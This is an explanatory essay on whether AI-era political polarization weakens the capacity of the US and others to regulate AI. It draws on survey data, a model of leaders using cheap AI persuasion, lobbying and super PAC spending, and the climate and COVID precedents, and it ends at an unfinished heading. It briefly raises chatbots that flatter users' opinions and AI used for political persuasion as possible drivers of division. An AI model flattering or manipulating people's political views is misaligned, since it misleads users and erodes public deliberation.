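# Does AI-Era Polarization Undermine the Collective Capacity to Govern AI?

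## What polarization is and what governing AI requires

Political polarization is the division of a public, or of its leaders, into opposed camps. Governing artificial intelligence (AI) means agreeing on rules for how companies and governments may build and use AI systems, enacting those rules, and coordinating them with other countries. Many researchers suspect the two are connected. AI already orders the posts people see on social media, and many people now talk to chatbots. If these systems set people against each other, they could weaken the public cooperation on which any AI law depends. Whether this is happening depends on several causal questions, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

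The question is especially relevant to the United States, where most of the research comes from. In a June and July 2026 survey of 1,320 American adults, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet as of early December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. President Trump's executive order of June 2 relies on AI developers to volunteer, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* Party division is an obvious possible cause of the lack of legislation, but company lobbying, technical difficulty or fear of falling behind China could also explain it.

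### Affective, issue and elite polarization

Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters. Issue polarization is the distance between the parties' positions on a policy question. Elite polarization is division among politicians and party leaders. Everyday talk of a "polarized country" doesn't distinguish between these, although they can change independently. The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes*, a web page on American survey data, gives the example of two people who agree almost entirely about taxes or immigration but each think the other is selfish or untrustworthy.

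Issue, affective and elite polarization can change by very different amounts, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that in 2000, 75% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans want a safety test for some product, and supporters of each party rate their own side's warmth at 70 out of 100 and the other side's at 50. In 2020, the same percentages want the test and people still rate their own side at 70, but they rate the other side at 25. Issue polarization on the test has stayed at 10 points, while affective polarization has risen from 20 to 45. Suppose also that 60% of Democratic legislators and 50% of Republican legislators vote for the test in 2000, and that 95% and 5% do in 2020. Elite polarization on the test has then risen from 10 points to 90, even though no voter has changed their mind about it.

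*Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) measured only issue polarization, on dimensions such as economic left–right and social liberalism, and concluded that even this one kind of polarization is several separable things. A country can be sharply divided on one dimension and hardly at all on another.

Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer". Interviewers for the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, ask people to rate each party from 0 to 100. They explain that a rating above 50 means warm and favorable feelings, below 50 means not caring much for the party, and 50 means neither. With two parties, the score is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other.

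With more than two parties, the calculation needs weights. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), subtract the respondent's rating of each rival party from the rating of their own, and weight each difference by that rival's share of all the rivals' supporters. Suppose a voter rates her own party 80 and two rivals 40 and 60, and the first rival has three quarters of the rivals' supporters. The differences are 40 and 20, so her score is (0.75 × 40) + (0.25 × 20) = 35. The country's score is the average over everyone who identifies with a party.

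Thermometer scores may overstate how much ordinary voters dislike one another. *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), an article on the 2024 ANES from the political science site Good Authority, cautions that a cold rating is not evidence of hatred. It adds that people who rate "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party" seem to have leaders and activists in mind more than the neighbors who vote for them.

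Polls on policy are easy to misread because a wide gap between the parties can exist alongside majority support in both. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said that the government had done too little on AI. The 22-point gap measures issue polarization. It would be the same size if the figures were 60% and 38%, but then only one party would have a majority in favor. Having majorities in both parties bears on whether a politician from either one can vote for a rule without defying most of their own supporters.

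### The four tasks of governing AI

Governing capacity is a society's ability to agree on rules for AI, enact them, keep them in force and make agreements with other countries. Each task is vulnerable to a different mix of types of polarization.

Citizens and officials need a roughly common view of the problem before anyone can write a rule. They may agree that the government does too little and still differ on whether the danger lies in lost jobs, in chatbots that harm children or in advanced systems that escape human control. Issue polarization directly threatens this common view. Affective polarization threatens it through party cues, the signals of where a party or its leader stands that supporters use to form their own opinions. Someone who distrusts the other party may oppose a rule because that party backs it. Cues on AI may still have been weak in early 2026. The Annenberg Public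 Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, on the spring round of the same survey, quotes the political scientist Matt Levendusky as saying that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do".

Passing a rule depends on legislators, so elite polarization matters most. Agreement between the parties is especially important in the United States because most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to end debate, which normally requires votes from both parties. Voters' dislike of the other party can also discourage compromise, because a legislator who works with that party may lose the next primary election. Boxell and colleagues list less effective government among the possible consequences of affective polarization.

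That consequence is disputed, however. Several American researchers have concluded from experiments that affective polarization may not be so dangerous. In the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?*, Berntzen, a co-author of a 2026 survey experiment in nine democracies, responds that dislike in the United States may have grown too strong for an experiment to reduce. If so, experiments there would have difficulty detecting any harm that exists.

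A rule must also outlast the government that made it. Elite polarization puts this at risk when power changes hands. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025. A statute is much harder to undo than an order, but a hostile administration can still decline to enforce it.

American voters' feelings about leaders may add to this risk. Reiljan, Garzia and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns of Affective Polarization toward Parties and Leaders across the Democratic World*, compared voters' 0 to 10 ratings of parties and their leaders in 102 elections in 40 democracies between 1996 and 2019. In 37 of the 40 countries, voters were more divided over parties than over leaders. The United States was the only country where voters were significantly more divided over leaders, and its 2016 contest between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton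 had the highest ratio of leader to party polarization of any election in the study. The study did not examine what happens to laws, but if American hostility centers on presidents, a new president has more reason to target a rule that voters associate with the previous one.

Agreements with other countries add a further hurdle, because a US treaty needs two thirds of the Senate and foreign governments have reason to discount a promise that the next president may break. Elite polarization is again the main threat, since voters seem fairly united where pollsters have asked. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats favored working toward a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons after reading arguments on both sides. Divisions inside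 the other signatories matter too, but the evidence on them is limited. According to *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025), many countries, including authoritarian states, have no numerical estimates of affective polarization.

### The claim as a chain of four links

The argument that polarization undermines the governing of AI has four links:

1. AI raises polarization. Feeds that favor whatever provokes a reaction, and chatbots that flatter their users' opinions, make people more extreme or more hostile.
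2. Polarization reaches AI as an issue. The parties take opposed positions on AI rules, and their supporters follow.
3. Divided institutions then fail to act. Legislatures pass no rule, or the next government undoes it.
4. Failure at home weakens agreements abroad. A country that cannot regulate its own companies cannot credibly promise other countries that it will.

The first link is often treated as settled. In *Position*, a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) write that affective polarization has intensified and that social media platforms have amplified polarization. One of the sources they cite for the rise is Boxell and colleagues, who found that affective polarization fell in six of the twelve countries they studied.

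Even if the first link fails, and feeds and chatbots do little to people's politics, the other three could still hold. American parties were far apart on many subjects before either technology existed, and an older quarrel can spread to AI as it spreads to anything else. The conclusion would then be about "AI-era" division, which coincides with the technology, rather than "AI-caused" division. Redesigning feeds and chatbots might restore some governing capacity if AI is the cause, but even a perfectly designed feed would change little if AI is only the newest thing to fight over. In that case, the remedies lie with party leaders and the rules of legislatures.

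The second link is not necessary either. A Congress that quarrels about budgets and judges may never find time for an AI bill that both parties like, so gridlock could block AI legislation even if AI never becomes a partisan issue. The fourth link does not always hold, because a president can make some international commitments without the legislature, though a successor can drop those more easily. The chain is best read as one of several routes to failure.

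### How affective polarization has moved

American partisans have grown colder toward the other party, while their feelings about their own have barely changed. On the ANES thermometer, their rating of the other party fell from 48.0 in 1978 to 20.6 in 2024, according to the University of Arizona, while their rating of their own party went from 70.7 to 70.1. Good Authority, which counts live interviews separately, puts the 2024 rating of the other party at 26. The two figures probably differ because people who fill in the questionnaire on their own give ratings some 6 to 8 points colder. Live interviews alone still show a fall of 22 points.

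Polarization trends differ among other rich democracies. Boxell and colleagues assembled 149 surveys from twelve countries over about four decades and fitted a straight line to each country's scores. The American score rose fastest, by 5.6 points a decade. Scores rose more slowly in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, and fell in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany, where the decline was 3.7 points a decade. Switzerland's estimated rise of 5.1 points a decade is based on only six surveys and is statistically indistinguishable from the American one.

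Countries where polarization has risen steeply are also not necessarily the most polarized. Reiljan and colleagues found the strongest feelings about leaders in Turkey, with most of Central and Eastern Europe close behind, and the weakest in countries with broad coalition governments, such as the Netherlands and Switzerland. Americans' division over parties, as opposed to leaders, is not especially high by international standards. Even where the overall gap between voters' feelings toward their own party and toward others has stayed level, its composition may have changed. *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2025) uses 143 elections from 1961 to 2022 to compare how far voters rate their own party above the neutral midpoint with how far they rate the others below it. Dislike grew relative to liking in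 ten of the twelve countries. It is now the stronger feeling in Greece, Italy, Spain and the United States.

Social media cannot have started the rise in American polarization, which counts against the simplest version of the first link. Iyengar and Krupenkin date the start of growing partisan animosity to the 1980s, long before Facebook opened in 2004, and Boxell and colleagues found the gap already widening by 0.28 points a year before 2000. Social media could have helped speed up the rise, since the gap widened by 0.93 points a year after 2000, and Iyengar and Krupenkin also describe dramatic growth in the two decades before they wrote.

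Even so, people in the other eleven countries went online too, and affective polarization did not rise faster where internet use grew faster. Of the explanations that Boxell and colleagues compared across countries, elite polarization had one of the strongest associations with the trend in affective polarization, a statistically significant one. They caution that twelve countries are too few to settle causes, and that hostile voters may push politicians apart as much as politicians divide voters.

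## The case that division will keep AI from being governed

People who expect division to defeat AI governance usually argue that public support for rules counts for little once politicians and activists have sorted into opposing camps. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) predicts that agreement on federal AI regulation will be almost unimaginable this year, and probably until early 2029, whichever party controls Congress. The broader argument has four steps, each resting on a different mix of evidence and inference.

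The argument that AI raises polarization, the first link in the case, begins with experiments in which chatbots changed people's minds. These experiments are evidence that persuasion is becoming cheaper, but the claim that this will divide a society is an inference. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) gives the most careful reasoning for it. However, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) found that contact with AI versions of the other party's supporters made people less hostile.

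There is good evidence for the second link, that polarization reaches AI as an issue, but it comes from climate change and COVID-19. On AI itself, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes Democrats turning anxiety about AI into a theme for the next presidential race. That could become a strong party cue, but whether Republican voters would react against it is a guess.

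The third link is that divided institutions fail to act. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, reports that lawmakers under pressure to act agree on little. The claim that party division is the reason is an inference. Democrats also disagree with one another. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft plan that a leading House Democrat undercut.

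The fourth link, from failure at home to failure abroad, is an extrapolation from climate policy. Guber (2017) writes in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* that conservative opposition to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty limiting greenhouse gases, isolated the United States from its partners.

If all four links hold, polarization reinforces itself, because a legislature too divided to regulate AI leaves in place the feeds and chatbots that divide it.

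### Why a leader might want a divided public

Most researchers treat polarization as a by-product of things such as income inequality, media markets or party strategy. Kunievsky, a researcher at the University of Chicago, asks whether leaders with cheap tools of persuasion would choose polarization.

His model has a leader, whom he calls an "elite", and two possible policies, such as strict and light rules for AI. The leader's preferred policy depends on circumstances, which may change from one period to the next. The leader can enact that policy only if at least half the public supports it. Enacting it is worth H to the leader, and getting the other policy is worth nothing.

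The leader can also move public opinion at a cost, c, which depends on how far opinion moves but not on the direction. Kunievsky makes this cost convex, so each additional point costs more than the one before, because changing the minds of a small group is much easier than changing a whole society.

In the last period, the leader has no future to plan for. A leader who already has half the public spends nothing. A leader who doesn't can either give up and get nothing, or move support to exactly 50%, since going further would cost more and gain nothing. Moving support is worthwhile only if it costs less than H, so the leader closes the gap to 50% if it is below the cutoff where the cost equals H, and leaves any larger gap alone.

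Suppose H = 1 and persuasion costs k times the square of the gap. Support for the leader's policy is 35%, so the gap is 0.15 and its square is 0.0225.

- If k = 100, reaching 50% costs 2.25. The policy is worth only 1, so the leader gives up.
- If k = 25, reaching 50% costs 0.56, and the leader pays.

When k falls from 100 to 25, the cutoff rises from 10 points to 20, so cheaper persuasion puts more of the public's opinions within the leader's reach.

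So far the leader has only pushed a minority up to half. One period earlier, the leader must think ahead and, surprisingly, can do better by weakening a majority that already agrees. Suppose 65% of the public supports the policy the leader wants today, but there is an even chance that the leader will want the opposite policy next time. When k = 25, reversing that majority later would cost 0.56, so doing nothing now has an expected cost of 0.28. Lowering support to 60% today would cost 0.06 and reduce the cost of a later reversal to 0.25, or 0.125 on average, for a total of about 0.19. When k = 100, a later reversal is too expensive to attempt, so the leader has no reason to prepare for it and support stays at 65%.

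Kunievsky proves that this holds generally and calls it the "polarization pull". A single leader either leaves opinion alone or moves it toward 50%. Once opinion reaches 50%, the leader keeps it there, because a small shift is then enough to win a majority for whatever the leader wants next. As persuasion gets cheaper, leaders intervene from a wider range of starting points and reach an even split sooner. Higher stakes and greater patience have a similar effect.

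Competition can reverse the result. Kunievsky adds a second leader who always wants the opposite policy and alternates in power with the first. An even split now hurts the first leader, because the rival can win a majority without spending anything on persuasion. Take the same 65% support and k = 25, with the rival governing next. Overturning the majority would cost the rival 0.56, less than the policy's value of 1, so the rival would do it. If the first leader spends 0.06 to raise support to 70%, overturning the majority would cost the rival the full 1, and the rival gives up. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock". With the same persuasion costs, a leader who is secure in office moves support from 65% to 60%, while one who expects to hand over power moves it to 70%.

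This protection depends on persuasion remaining fairly expensive. In the example, once k falls below 4, the rival would gain by turning even a unanimous public, so no majority is safe. Kunievsky's numerical solutions for a 600-period contest show a similar pattern: opinion can settle near consensus when persuasion is expensive, and it converges on an even split when persuasion is cheap for both leaders. He describes the effect of AI under competition as uncertain, but his premise is that AI is making persuasion very cheap, and in that case his results support the pessimistic view.

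It is unclear how far this applies to governing AI, because "polarization" in the model means only that opinion is evenly split. It doesn't measure hostility or the distance between parties. Support of 50% could mean that half of each party agrees, which is no issue polarization. Applied to the Annenberg survey, Kunievsky's measure would use the overall figure of 68% and ignore the gap between the parties. He acknowledges that he chose the measure for convenience and that it does not cover every kind of polarization.

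Kunievsky also assumes that enough spending always moves opinion, but real audiences may resist a persuader they distrust. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots were less persuasive when people thought they were politically biased. Many citizens would see a chatbot working for a party in power as biased.

The most serious gap is that the model has no parties and no legislature. Whatever half the public accepts becomes policy at once. An evenly split public is therefore the easiest one to govern, since the leader always gets the policy he or she wants. But the policy doesn't last, because a leader who has a change of mind can reverse it with little effort. Even if Kunievsky is right, the model gives much more support to the fear that AI rules won't last than to the fear that nobody will pass them. He names a reduced capacity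 for collective problem-solving among the harms of polarization, but he leaves those harms out of the model.

### Safety advocates against accelerationists

Another version of the case concerns the small number of people who work on AI policy and doesn't depend on voters. Safety advocates want precautions against catastrophic harm from advanced AI, while accelerationists want fast development with few restrictions. *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American technology think tank, argues that "negative polarization", in which people take positions because their rivals oppose them, has begun between the two camps and makes productive compromise impossible.

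The commentary also argues that division distracts both camps from the defenders of the status quo, who in the writer's view almost always drive politics. Each camp focuses instead on the other's most visible project. Safety advocates worry about the accelerationists' super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Accelerationists worry about SB 53, a California law requiring transparency from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The writer thinks that law does little harm and some good.

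This argument has force because accelerationists and safety advocates may not be far apart. Ball (2025), in *The Future and Its Friends*, points out that few accelerationists deny the risks of AI and few safety advocates would regulate away its benefits. He proposes an alliance that would begin with preemption, in which federal law would override the state AI rules he considers harmful. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, adds that both camps have a reason to settle because they risk losing influence within their own political coalitions. But Leicht saw them heading for escalation instead, with $200 million in super PACs on the accelerationist side. If these writers are right, a deal can fail even when its terms would suit both sides.

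The escalation came, but it was less one-sided than Leicht feared. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs on the 2026 midterm elections at $72.3 million as of November 6. Groups favoring safety or hostile to the AI industry spent $44.4 million, and their opponents spent $27.9 million. But spending against someone may reflect a real disagreement about policy, so it doesn't prove negative polarization.

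An episode from September 2026 shows how hard it is to separate hostility to the messenger from disagreement about policy. After the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace, Basu reports, President Trump's accelerationist allies treated the warnings as a ploy to obtain favorable regulation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down. His reply may reflect hostility, but it is also an argument about whether the government should bind a company's competitors, and someone with no dislike of safety advocates could make it.

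"Impossible" is too strong. California enacted SB 53 during the feud, but Democrats control the state's government, so the law is weak evidence of what Congress could do. The camps also keep changing. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (2024), Arnold and Toner blamed a feud between "doomers", who fear catastrophe, and "ethicists", who focus on present harms such as discrimination. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, a discussion event at Harvard, had three camps (accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics), and Gage counts six.

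The camps also don't match the parties. Ball told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the "doomers" fit in better on the political right than on the left. A dispute whose sides change every year or so is less likely to harden the way party loyalties have. It may also be harder to settle, since nobody can be sure who speaks for each side. The evidence to look for is a specific bill that failed because the two camps disliked each other, and no one in this debate has yet identified one.

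### The precedents of climate change and COVID-19

The argument with the most data behind it is historical. Support for AI rules crosses party lines today, as support for environmental protection once did. Guber recounts that the Senate passed the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act with no votes against, and that only one House member withheld support. In 1990, 89 senators voted to expand the law, and the House approved the expansion 401 to 25. One cosponsor was Jim Inhofe, a Republican who 25 years later carried a snowball onto the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming.

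In 2015, 89% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told Gallup pollsters that global warming would happen within their lifetime. Politicians had separated even further: by 2013, the average gap between the parties in Congress exceeded 70 points on a scorecard of votes kept by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group.

Guber's explanation is that support had always been broad but shallow. Environmental rules imposed costs on industry, and once public attention faded, politicians had less reason to defy their own party's factions. Conservative foundations and think tanks organized against international environmental regulation around the time of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. Moderate Republicans were also disappearing from Congress. Voters had little time to study a complicated subject, so they took their cues from politicians they trusted.

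Voters also respond to cues from the opposing party. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage between 1986 and 2014, and ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans. They conclude that statements by Democratic leaders provoked a backlash that made Republican voters more skeptical about climate change. A party that champions AI regulation may likewise reduce support for it among the other party's voters.

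The American public split over COVID-19 in weeks, whereas it had taken decades to split over climate change. Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020), in *Elusive consensus*, tested whether they could identify the party of a member of Congress from the text and date of a tweet about the pandemic, and found that the parties were sending different messages. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), in *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, found party differences among 3,000 adults surveyed as early as March 20–23, 2020. In a May poll cited in *Political Identity Over Personal Impact*, 97% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were seriously worried about the virus. Eichengreen (2020), in *Individualism, Polarization and Recovery from the COVID-19 Crisis*, says that when one party's representatives endorse masks, the other party's members automatically reject them.

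The pandemic gives reason to doubt that a serious AI accident would unite the public, as some people hope. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) used smartphone locations and 13,334 survey responses and found that the party gap in behavior and beliefs lasted from April 2020 to February 2021, even among people at higher risk of dying.

Both precedents show that party cues can split an issue, but not that every issue must split. Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020), in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, studied Canada in the same spring. None of the 1,260 tweets about COVID-19 they read by members of Parliament, from any party, called concern about the virus exaggerated. In their survey of 2,499 Canadians, supporters of the three main national parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or in how much they kept their distance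 from others, after accounting for ideology and demographics. Canadians and Americans faced the same virus, so the difference between the two countries probably lay in what their politicians said.

Public support for a policy also depends on who proposes it. Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Politicians Polarize and Experts Depolarize Public Support for COVID-19 Management Policies*, tested almost 13,000 people in seven countries and found that support was higher when nonpartisan experts or a coalition of both parties' leaders proposed a measure. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that political rhetoric explained much of American conservatives' doubt about climate change but none of their doubt about evolution. AI is new and technical, which makes it more like climate change than evolution.

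Signals on AI have so far split less neatly by party than they did on climate change. Hale (2026), in *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*, reports calls for more AI oversight from both the left and the right. Basu mentions a bill from the Republican Senate leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Some heads of AI companies are also asking for restraint, which had no equivalent in the fossil fuel industry. A Democratic presidential campaign against AI could change this quickly, but that has not happened yet.

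The pandemic is also a poor guide to what AI rules would require. Masks and distancing worked only if millions of people cooperated every day, so a divided public was a direct obstacle. A rule on safety testing binds a handful of companies and requires nothing of voters. Congress could also still act while the public was splitting. The Senate passed a relief package of about $2 trillion by 96 votes to 0 on March 25, 2020, two days after the Gadarian survey ended.

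Even the harm that polarization did during the pandemic is less certain than people often assume. In *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ipekci, Filsinger and colleagues (2025) screened 2,021 articles and found only nine studies that measured polarization itself rather than party membership. Four linked greater political polarization to less vaccination or less willingness to be vaccinated. Results for affective polarization were mixed. All nine studies looked at a single period, so they cannot show what caused what, and the reviewers judged the risk of biased samples to be high.

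The environmental precedent is more hopeful than pessimists who cite it tend to acknowledge. Mitch McConnell voted for the Clean Air Act amendments in 1990 and by 2014 was promising to rein in the agency that enforces them, yet the act is still law. Congress passed it while the parties agreed, and repealing it later would have required agreement they no longer had. The timing of a first AI statute is therefore very important, because gridlock makes it hard to repeal a law as well as to pass one.

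## The replies: other obstacles matter more, and AI can help people agree

The pessimistic case depends on divided institutions failing to act. Some critics reply that Congress still passes major laws when the parties are far apart, so something else must be holding AI rules back. Others accept that division is a serious obstacle but argue that AI could reduce it by letting many more people take part in discussions that bring opponents closer together.

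### What divided parties still pass

The political scientist David Mayhew tested the common belief that divided government means gridlock. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), he counted 267 major laws that Congress enacted between 1946 and 1990. Congress passed an average of 12.8 of them per two-year term when one party held the presidency and both chambers, and 11.7 when the parties shared control.

Divided government is not the same as polarization, and many of the Congresses Mayhew studied had conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans who readily voted with the other party. *The Limits of Party* (2020), by James Curry and Frances Lee, covers a more recent period. It tracks what majority parties set out to enact in each Congress since the 1980s and finds that they became neither better nor worse at enacting it as the parties moved apart. Majorities that succeeded usually had votes from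 both parties and gave up part of what they had wanted. If Curry and Lee are right, a bipartisan AI bill such as the one from Thune and Klobuchar is taking the usual route to becoming law.

Sarah Binder, another political scientist, objects that a count of laws means little without a count of the problems that needed them. She used New York Times editorials to list the issues facing each Congress, then calculated the share that ended without a law. That share was higher when Congress had fewer moderates and when the House and Senate were further apart politically. Her measure suits AI better than Mayhew's because the complaint about AI is that Congress hasn't passed a law.

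Curry and Lee's finding is also limited because the Senate's 60-vote threshold makes enacted laws look bipartisan no matter how many other bills polarization has killed. Their research is a good reason to doubt Basu's forecast of years of paralysis, but it can't show that polarization leaves the odds of passing a law unchanged.

### Money from the AI industry

Industry money is probably the most popular rival explanation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that, ahead of the 2026 midterms, AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. The center, which campaigns for stricter election-finance rules, says the industry backs helpful candidates of either party and drowns out ordinary voters. If so, a Congress of moderates would face the same pressure.

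The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and preemption of state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The network announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of technology writer Molly White's tracker, implies that the network's filings show only about $76 million, excluding an apparent $5 million transfer between its own committees. The network spent $37.6 million of this in 50 races: $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.6 million supporting Democrats and $8.2 million opposing Democrats.

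The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets its money mainly from Anthropic. WYSU (2026) reports that the company announced a $20 million contribution to a related nonprofit in February. Citation Needed's *Networks*, a snapshot from earlier in the campaign, shows Public First spending $20.8 million, including $15.6 million to support Democrats and $4.7 million to support Republicans.

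Meta, which runs the third operation, put $45 million into a bipartisan super PAC that fights state AI bills and $65 million into two more, one for each party, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). All three operations thus spend money to win support in both parties, which would be a waste if party loyalty alone decided how legislators vote on AI.

These totals are approximate. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, uses White's tracker to put AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, which is more than Gage's total. Gage's figure for the whole anti-regulation side is also lower than the tracker's figure for Leading the Future alone. Gage and White evidently classify the groups differently.

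It is harder to say whether the money had any effect. A CNBC article republished by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, reported during the primaries that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won, with two still to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost one. These records are less impressive than they look, because the networks put much of their money on likely winners. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

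Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost the closest races. For example, Leading the Future spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side favored by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, though most of the money in those races came from cryptocurrency. Republicans had a bad night generally, so the losses may have had more to do with the party than with AI. Public First could claim a success in Colorado's 8th District, where it had spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent who lost.

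The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent over $8 million to defeat him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but his policy was not defeated, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and, as Fortune (2026) reports, then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda.

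The election results therefore give little support to the idea that campaign money blocks AI rules. But money can influence lawmakers without affecting election results. White argues that the cryptocurrency network's leverage in Congress depended on lawmakers being afraid of it, and fear can lead a legislator to quietly drop a bill. Lobbying also continues after the election.

Money and polarization can reinforce each other, which makes it hard to say which matters more. Blocking a bill in the Senate takes 41 votes. Suppose 35 senators would oppose anything the other party sponsors. An industry that dislikes the bill then needs to win over only 6 of the remaining 65. If no senator voted out of party loyalty, the same industry would need to win over all 41.

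### China, speed and honest disagreement

Three other obstacles would exist even if the parties got on well. Rivalry with China gives Republicans and Democrats the same reason to hesitate, because a country that slows its own companies loses out immediately and benefits fully only if its rival slows too. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, writes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan treats AI as a race to win. The rivalry can also help a law pass if it spends money on companies instead of restraining them. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidized American chip factories, passed the Senate 64 to 33 with votes from both parties.

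Speed is an obstacle to enforcing laws as well as drafting them. Tran, a policy analyst in Washington, argues that AI is spreading faster than government agencies can build the capacity to oversee it. Even if a united legislature wrote a good law, agencies could still lack the staff to apply it.

People who want regulation also disagree about what it should do. Tran says that safety advocates want licenses for frontier models, mandatory audits before release and an international regime. "Skeptics", who regard AI as an ordinary technology, would rather strengthen consumer protection, audit hiring software for bias and apply antitrust law. In Tran's view, disputes between these two groups have often stalled regulation and left accelerationists unopposed.

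Such disagreement can arise even with little party division, as it did in California, where Democrats run the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier developers, in 2024. He then convened experts whose recommendations shaped the milder SB 53. The disagreement was about substance, and further discussion helped settle it.

A scorecard of Congress also suggests that the parties are not far apart on AI rules themselves. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) on their votes and public statements. The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. If elite polarization on AI safety rules is that small, it is a weak explanation for the lack of such rules. But a party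 whose members all score 3 has the same average as one split evenly between 1 and 5, and only the first could easily agree on a bill. Many members have also cast few votes on AI, so their scores may rest largely on statements that don't commit them to anything.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Union is a useful comparison because its AI law had broad support. Ambassadors from all 27 member states endorsed the AI Act in February 2024, and the European Parliament approved it the next month by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The act bans a few uses of AI and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

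European officials began to retreat before most of the act applied. In February 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, gave up on a companion law about liability for harm from AI because it did not expect agreement. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the main high-risk rules, due in August 2026, by up to 16 months, and easing some duties for smaller companies. It said that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late, and that heavy compliance costs made European firms less competitive. Parliament and the member states agreed to a postponement in 2026.

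Tran, writing a month before the Commission's proposal, blamed lobbying by large technology companies, resistance from member states and trade pressure from the United States. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how much each contributed, but earlier history supports part of the list. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on general-purpose models, and France and Germany had promising AI companies to protect. The disagreement was between national industrial interests more than between parties. The speed of AI development also played a part, because the Commission had drafted the act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through.

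Europe's experience therefore shows that an AI law can lose some of its force without much partisan conflict, but not that such conflict is harmless. The European Parliament has many parties and no permanent majority, so its members must build coalitions to pass laws, which may be one reason the act passed. The retreat was also milder than in Washington. Europe postponed parts of a law that remains in force, while Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office. Two cases that differ in so many ways can't settle the question, but a plausible reading is that industry pressure and missing standards weaken rules wherever they exist, while American polarization has more effect on whether there are rules and whether they survive an election.

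### Using AI to make deliberation cheaper

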